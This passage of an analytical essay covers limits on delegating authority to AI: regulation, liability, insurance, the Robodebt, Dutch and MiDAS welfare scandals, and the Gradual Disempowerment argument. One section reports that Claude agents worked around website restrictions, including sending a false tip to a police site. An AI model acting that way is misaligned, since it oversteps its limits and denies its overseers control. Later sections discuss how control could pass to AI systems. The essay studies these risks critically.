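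The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. It covers "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, dismissal, credit scoring, public benefits and assistance for judges. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Employers and agencies must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so it permits level 3, and often level 4. It also does not require agencies to prove that their overseers catch mistakes, which is the evidence Ben Green wants.

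These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports that negotiators reached a political agreement on changes to the Act in the spring of 2026. Firms therefore have longer to build systems that involve little human oversight and will be expensive to redesign later.

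The EU's directive on platform work is narrower but stricter. It covers companies such as Uber that organise work through an app, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must explain such a decision in writing and review it if the worker asks. Workers can also demand an explanation if the platform refuses to pay them. Software may still assign trips, set pay and calculate ratings, so it can reduce a driver's income to almost nothing without closing his account.

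California's legislature passed a similar rule for employers in general in 2026, the "No Robo Bosses Act". It would forbid employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). If they relied on it "primarily", a person would have to "corroborate" its output. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature or veto in mid-September. He had vetoed an earlier version in 2025.

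Such a law would end arrangements like the one at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse, where a dismissal went ahead if the supervisor did nothing. It would have less effect if the supervisor only had to glance at the same figures and agree. The definition of corroboration would therefore matter more than the ban itself. Courts would have to ask how the supervisor reached her view, as the Amsterdam judges did in Uber's case.

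### Liability and insurance

A firm that has to pay for its software's mistakes has a reason to limit delegation even where no law requires human review. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. If the chatbot had been a legal person, the argument might have been much harder to dismiss.

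Liability works best when the harm is easy to see and trace. A new EU directive treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for injury or damaged property without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It does not cover a wrongly refused loan or an unfair dismissal, which are the mistakes software in management and government is most likely to make.

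It may also be unclear who should pay. The Law Commission gives the example of a medical system whose underlying model, data and software come from different firms. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* quotes the Commission's warning that legal uncertainty can be "an impediment to obtaining appropriate insurance", which can stop projects from starting.

Insurers have begun to withdraw from some of this risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked regulators to let them exclude claims related to AI. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for the industry, offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026.

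Suppose software would save a firm $400,000 a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $30 million claim, an expected annual loss of $300,000. If an insurer covers such claims for $350,000 a year, the firm gains $50,000 and will probably use the software. Without insurance, a firm worth $100 million would gain more on average but would risk nearly a third of its value, which many boards would refuse to do. An uninsured firm worth $2 million can lose only $2 million, so its expected annual loss is $20,000 and it gains $380,000 on average.

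When insurers exclude AI from their coverage, large, cautious firms hold back from delegating to it, while small firms that could not compensate their victims go ahead. A law requiring insurance would correct this, as such laws do for drivers. The exclusions may be temporary, since insurers can price a risk once they have enough claims to study. The German insurer Munich Re has sold cover for errors by AI since 2018.

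### Professions that defend their work

Professional bodies can stop software from doing work that the law reserves for licensed people. In January 2023 the company DoNotPay planned to have a chatbot tell a defendant in traffic court, through an earpiece, what to say. It dropped the plan after officials of state bar associations, which regulate lawyers, warned its founder that he could face prosecution.

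Some laws in this area protect only the professional title. A Tennessee law passed in April 2026 forbids developers to advertise an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. The law still allows the software to give the same advice if its developer describes it differently. Private parties can sue over violations (LexBlog, 2026). Maine's law of the same month applies to providing a service as well as advertising it, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026).

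Professions have less control over what their own members do with AI. Rules against unlicensed practice do not stop a licensed lawyer from signing a chatbot's draft, and she has a financial reason to let the chatbot do more of her work as long as she can charge for the result. Professional resistance will therefore probably keep humans in these jobs longer than it keeps them in charge of the decisions.

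### AI agents that work around restrictions

Unreliable conduct is a more direct reason not to delegate. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

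Anthropic called the impact minimal, and the police system had marked the tip as spam. But the company took two months to detect and report the incident, which the police called "unacceptable". A manager can correct a bad recommendation before it takes effect, but not an action she doesn't know about. Working around a restriction is also worse than an ordinary mistake for anyone who wants to delegate, because principals use restrictions to limit an agent's discretion.

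Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This immediately limited Claude's real authority, because an agent cannot act on a website it cannot reach. But the company was still delegating a large share of its research to Claude.

More reliable models may not reduce the number of incidents. If an agent does something harmful in one of every 10 million actions, a company whose agents take a billion actions a month will have 100 incidents a month. If the next model is ten times as reliable but the company uses it thirty times as much, it will have 300 a month. The company delegates more because each task is less risky, but the public sees three times as many incidents and may demand that it delegate less.

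### Which brakes are weakening?

Apart from regulation, most constraints on delegation depend on how often AI makes mistakes. As error rates fall, firms expect fewer lawsuits, insurers can offer cover more cheaply, and professions find it harder to argue that clients need a human, so these constraints are likely to weaken together. They are probably the main limit on AI's real authority today, since a firm that fears an expensive failure will restrict what its software can do whether or not a regulator is watching. A serious accident could strengthen them again, but probably only in the line of work where it happened.

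Rules that require humans to hold certain offices apply however few errors AI makes, so they could keep every board and cabinet human for decades. Most of these rules would still allow software to determine what the board or cabinet decides. But Delaware's proposal shows that a state may drop such rules to attract business, long before voters want an AI minister.

Rules on decisions could limit the use of even very accurate software, because workers keep their right to a human decision however often the software is right. The SCHUFA ruling and the platform directive have strengthened these rules in Europe, while Britain's new law and the delay to the AI Act have weakened them. How much the rules limit the authority AI holds in practice will depend on whether courts keep examining what determined the outcome, as the EU's judges did in SCHUFA, or accept a signature as proof that a person decided.

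## Can authority given to machines be taken back?

Governments have taken authority back from software several times. In the best-documented cases, welfare agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan used software to help accuse tens or hundreds of thousands of people of taking money they were not entitled to. Each agency gave way only after lawyers, judges or journalists intervened. Some researchers expect such reversals to become harder, because institutions will depend more on AI and less on the people who might object.

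### Three welfare systems that failed

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, produced false debts by averaging people's income. Australians on unemployment benefit reported their earnings every fortnight, and the benefit fell as they earned more. The tax office usually knew only a person's earnings for the whole year. Robodebt's software divided that figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

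Suppose a woman is out of work and on benefit for 13 fortnights, then earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her annual income is $26,000, or $1,000 a fortnight on average. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the software calculates from this average that she was overpaid $450 in each fortnight on benefit. It bills her for $5,850, although she owes nothing.

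Officials had previously treated such mismatches as a reason to investigate. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier, and the debt stood if she did not reply. Without the investigations, the agency could send about 20,000 letters a week, as many as it used to send in a year.

Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. An appeal might have produced a binding judgment, but the department neither appealed nor changed its practice. It stopped the practice only in November 2019, more than four years after the scheme's first trials, when the government conceded in a Federal Court case brought by Victoria Legal Aid that Deanna Amato's debt was unlawful.

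The government had by then claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and collected $751 million of it. It repaid that money and cancelled the remaining debts. In 2020 it agreed to pay $112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further $475 million. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It recommended a new legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them.

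Australia has continued to automate welfare. Employers now report wages to the tax office every payday, and the welfare agency uses these figures to fill in claimants' earnings, so it no longer needs to average their annual income. But in 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that officials had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 job seekers under another partly automated system. Parliament had required officials to consider each person's circumstances before cancelling payments, and nobody had properly built that requirement into the process.

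People made more of the decisions in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 the tax authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model based scores partly on whether applicants were Dutch citizens and did not show officials why a score was high.

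The model influenced who came under suspicion, but officials and judges then caused most of the harm. They read the law to mean that parents who could not account for part of their childcare costs had to repay the whole benefit. A mother who had received €10,000 and lacked proof of one €200 payment could owe the full amount.

In 2014 the authority stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used the same childminding agency. The national ombudsman called for compensation in 2017, but the highest administrative court kept upholding demands for full repayment until October 2019. A lawyer for the families, two members of parliament and reporters from two news organisations kept up the pressure, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. It promised each wronged parent at least €30,000 and had recognised more than 40,000 of them by 2025.

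The tax authority dropped the model, but other Dutch agencies went on using algorithms to look for fraud. Amsterdam spent years designing a fairer algorithm to select welfare applications for investigation. New biases appeared when the city tried it on real applicants in 2023, and the city abandoned it before general use.

Michigan let software itself accuse people of unemployment fraud. In October 2013, the state's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS to compare people's claims with employers' records. When the two differed, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer used. If she did not answer within ten days, MiDAS could find her guilty of fraud and demand the money back, plus a penalty of four times the amount.

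The agency's first review covered 22,427 of these findings and concluded that 93 per cent were wrong. A fuller review put the error rate at 85 per cent for the 40,195 cases that software had decided alone, and at 44 per cent for 22,589 cases in which staff had played some part. Staff may have received different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure exactly how much they helped. Even in the cases involving staff, the agency wrongly accused about 10,000 people.

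Michigan ended the fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, 22 months after they began and a few months after a trade union and several claimants sued. The state's Supreme Court ruled only in 2022 that victims could claim damages, and the state then settled for $20 million. Michigan kept MiDAS running with staff making the fraud decisions, and in 2022 hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build a replacement.

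The three governments had no technical difficulty in stopping. They were slow because the agencies collected money from their own mistakes, while the losses fell on people with little influence. The property company Zillow reacted much faster when the losses were its own. It had used an algorithm to decide what to pay for houses it planned to resell. In October 2021 it stopped buying, and about two weeks later it closed its house-buying business and wrote off roughly $300 million.

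### The argument that people will lose their hold

The welfare scandals ended because people could still appeal, sue, publish and vote, and because governments still had to take notice. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could weaken the reasons governments and firms have to take notice. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly provide what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
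2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards conduct that harms people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. A loss of influence in one system leads to losses in the others.
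6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may not even be able to secure their own survival.

In the economy, people are both the main workers and the main customers. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink, people have less to spend, and firms have less reason to make what people want.

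Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute losses. Suppose people receive 80 of an economy's total income of 100. If the economy grows to 1,000 and their income doubles to 160, they are richer, but their share has fallen from 80 per cent to 16. Most investment will then serve somebody or something other than them. If AI-run firms also bid up the prices of land and energy until everything people need costs three times as much, their 160 buys only what 53 used to, and they have lost in absolute terms too.

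Culture has had a similar safeguard. Only people could spread ideas, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI can now write, spread and respond to ideas too. A small early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users published their conversations with it, and these became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from a different company.

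Kulveit and colleagues argue, much as Carvalho does, that a government has less reason to keep people content once it no longer needs them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. They add that elections could continue while politicians asked AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law meant.

The fifth step, the most distinctive part of the argument, is that using one system to rescue another can turn an economic problem into a political one. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can afford food and rent, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes, so they have less bargaining power if it cuts the payments. Meanwhile, companies could use their growing wealth to lobby for lower taxes and looser rules.

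Managers, ministers and consumers can bring all of this about just by continuing to choose whatever works best for them at the time, even if no AI wants power.

### What could make reversal harder

#### Lost skill

An institution can take a task back only if somebody still knows how to do it. The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill is a colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and doctors used it for only some patients.

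The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their centres introduced it. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and his colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less attentive when they worked without AI.

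The study did not assign doctors at random to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed. The centres performed far more colonoscopies in the later period, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. The detection rate with AI was 25.3 per cent, also below the earlier 28.4, which is odd if the only change was doctors' growing reliance on a helpful tool. Three months is also too short to show a permanent loss of skill. The result justifies testing for lost skill elsewhere, but it does not show how large the loss is or how long recovery takes.

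Institutions also lose skill when people leave. If a tenth of an agency's remaining caseworkers leave each year and nobody replaces them, 66 per cent are left after four years, about as long as Robodebt lasted, and 48 per cent after seven. The longer a reversal takes, the more skill the agency has to rebuild. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could begin before the software arrives, because firms and students won't invest in a skill they expect AI to take over.

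*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) describes how people may lose the ability to explain, challenge or refuse a decision, or to rebuild the process behind it, even if some experts keep their skills. Yao calls this "capacity dissolution". For example, a benefits agency might still employ a statistician who understands its model but have no caseworker who can tell a claimant the reason for a rule.

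Yao argues that each successful delegation removes a chance to practise judging whether to delegate, so the loss of that skill accumulates. The early signs, such as better-written reports and faster decisions, can look like progress. The argument is conceptual, and Yao does not measure the loss, but an agency could check for it by asking staff to explain a sample of decisions without the software's help.

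#### Dependence on suppliers

An agency may want to stop using a system but still depend on it. The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers using evidence from Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that reported shortfalls that did not exist. The High Court ruled in December 2019 that earlier versions had been unreliable. More than five years later the Post Office was still using Horizon, because its project to build a replacement had run late and over budget.

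Dependence of this kind would also make it hard to replace a system that decided whom to prosecute, which Horizon did not do. Suppose a faulty system costs an agency €3 million a year in complaints and corrections, and a replacement would cost €20 million and take four years. An official who expects to change jobs in two years will probably patch the old system. If the supplier keeps the scoring rules secret, the agency may not be able to rebuild them.

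An institution depends less on an AI supplier when others sell similar products. The Pentagon could plan to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days partly because other companies sold comparable models.

#### Rivals who do not reverse

The three welfare agencies had no competitors, so they could return work to officials without losing customers. A firm that returns work to its staff may lose business to rivals that keep automating. The same competitive pressure led both tenant-screening firms to drop human review. When Zillow stopped letting software price its purchases, its competitor Opendoor kept buying houses in much the same way.

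Countries face the same difficulty. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies might be the ones where people had the least influence. They therefore see limits on AI as mostly temporary measures. Firms also gain more from evading a limit when it costs them more money.

### Would people let it happen?

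The simplest objection to the idea that delegation is permanent is that owners and voters keep the right to revoke whatever they delegate. Shareholders can replace a board that relies on bad software, and voters can remove a government. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Evidence for one step toward permanent disempowerment does not establish the later steps. Robodebt, for example, shows that software can harm people on a large scale, but it ended in refunds.

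Kulveit and colleagues respond to the point about owners with a comparison from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. England's landed aristocrats owned most of the country's wealth when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs, so owning wealth does not guarantee keeping power in a period of fast growth. But the aristocrats lost power to other people rather than to machines, and they owned land while the growth was in industry. Shareholders in AI companies own the asset that is growing fastest, so the comparison is more worrying for everyone else than for them.

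Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised a different objection on the forum LessWrong when the paper appeared. He doubted that people would lose power in this way if developers could easily make each AI system do what its user intends. A shareholder with a loyal and very capable AI adviser could ask it whether her company was drifting from her interests and how to fix that. Greenblatt worried more about a few people using AI to seize power.

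Kulveit replied to objections of this kind in a February 2025 essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. He compared them to a shell game in which the ball is always under another cup. When he asks what will keep the economy serving people, critics point to the state. When he asks about the state, they point to voters or to culture, which AI is also changing. It is fair to ask critics how all the safeguards would hold at the same time, but this argument is less convincing against Greenblatt, whose safeguard is the AI itself. Their dispute depends largely on whether an owner who receives good advice can follow it without losing out to competitors who do not.

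AI could also strengthen oversight. Many Robodebt letters contained an error that a chatbot could now explain in a minute to anyone with a few payslips. Thousands of well-argued appeals in the first month might have ended the scheme years earlier. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI representatives that argue for people's interests, along with better forecasting and faster democratic procedures. They caution that officials may need even more AI to review what AI has done. This dependence matters less if the reviewing system comes from a different supplier and is accountable to the claimant.

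The welfare cases support Sahoo's emphasis on contesting decisions, since every reversal began with somebody who could still go to a tribunal, a court or a newspaper. They also suggest that protecting those routes is a more practical safeguard than trying to predict which systems will fail.

It is harder to explain, on this thesis, why people would accept losses they could see. Australians did not accept false debts, and a Dutch government fell over its treatment of parents. If AI left people unable to afford food, the reaction would probably be far larger, and it would come while they could still vote and most soldiers were human.

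Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why people might not take authority back. People whose incomes are rising may not notice that their share of power is falling. Those who notice may disagree about the cause or be unable to coordinate, especially if AI shapes what they read. By the time the losses are obvious, the state may be able to predict and suppress protest. Sharma and colleagues, in their study of conversations with Claude, raise the related possibility that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, even if what the teams produce reflects human values less and less.

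These answers work better for slow, relative losses than for sudden, absolute ones. They also depend on people becoming poorer before the state stops needing them, while they can still force a change. If the state stops needing them while they are comfortable, they may find out too late that they have lost this power. The paper gives no strong reason to expect either order.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the paper together with a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI add up until society can no longer absorb a shock. It objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require a sudden jump, but it does require AI to keep improving until it can replace most human work. If progress stopped at the level of 2026, employers and governments would still need people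 for much work. Progress has not slowed so far, but a war, a serious accident or a political decision could interrupt it.

### Power for AI or for its owners

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the danger that a few people will control AI from the danger that control will pass to AI systems themselves. One way to tell the two apart is to ask who could change the decisions. An Australian minister could have ended Robodebt by instructing his department to stop it, so the real authority belonged to the ministers and officials who had chosen the averaging rule.

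Power would have passed to AI if nobody could change the outcome without unacceptable losses. This could happen if officials no longer understood the system well enough to give it different instructions, or if a firm's owners could overrule their AI only by going bankrupt. The Dutch model was a small step this way, because the officials who used it could not see why it had picked a family, but the tax authority could still stop using it, and eventually did.

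A survey of experts suggests that, at least for the next few years, they worry more about power passing to people than to machines. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts judged 24 risks over a five-year horizon, including "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI decisions that reduce human control.

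The panel rated concentration of power in the groups that own or control AI among the five most severe risks, with an average severity of 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 5. It was also among the five risks that experts most often chose as a top concern, and 23.5 per cent put it in their top three. The panel gave it an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures, and 11 per cent if they took practical ones. A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. Loss of human agency was in neither top five, and its average severity was at most 3.44.

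The lower ranking is weak evidence against gradual disempowerment, which could take decades. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their scale may suit sudden disasters better than slow social change. Their experts may also be more worried than others in the field, since some volunteered and each rated only risks they knew well. The panel estimated at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe from each risk, even the lowest-ranked, with practical measures in place.

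Individual opinions vary widely. One panellist who cited gradual disempowerment put the chance of a catastrophe from lost agency at 10 per cent without new measures and 5 per cent with them. Another chose it as a top concern because they expected people to neglect it while they could still prevent the worst outcomes, and expected society to depend on AI agents too heavily to "just turn it off". The researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, sees a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. There is no record of similar events from which to calculate these figures, so they are best read as a measure of how worried each person is.

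MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the survey, also reports that the experts considered users and the general public the most exposed to harm from AI, but held developers and governments mainly responsible for preventing it. The welfare scandals illustrate this mismatch. In Australia, the officials who could switch off the software were not the people receiving false debts.

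The remedies available to people depend on whether power has passed to AI or to its owners. Courts, elections and competition law can restrain a minister or a company that controls a system, if somebody can find out who chose its rules. They are less useful when the people formally in charge no longer know how to run the institution without the system. Power could also pass to owners first and to AI later. A government that replaces independent officials with software may gain control over its own administration for a while, then have nobody left to warn it when the software is wrong.
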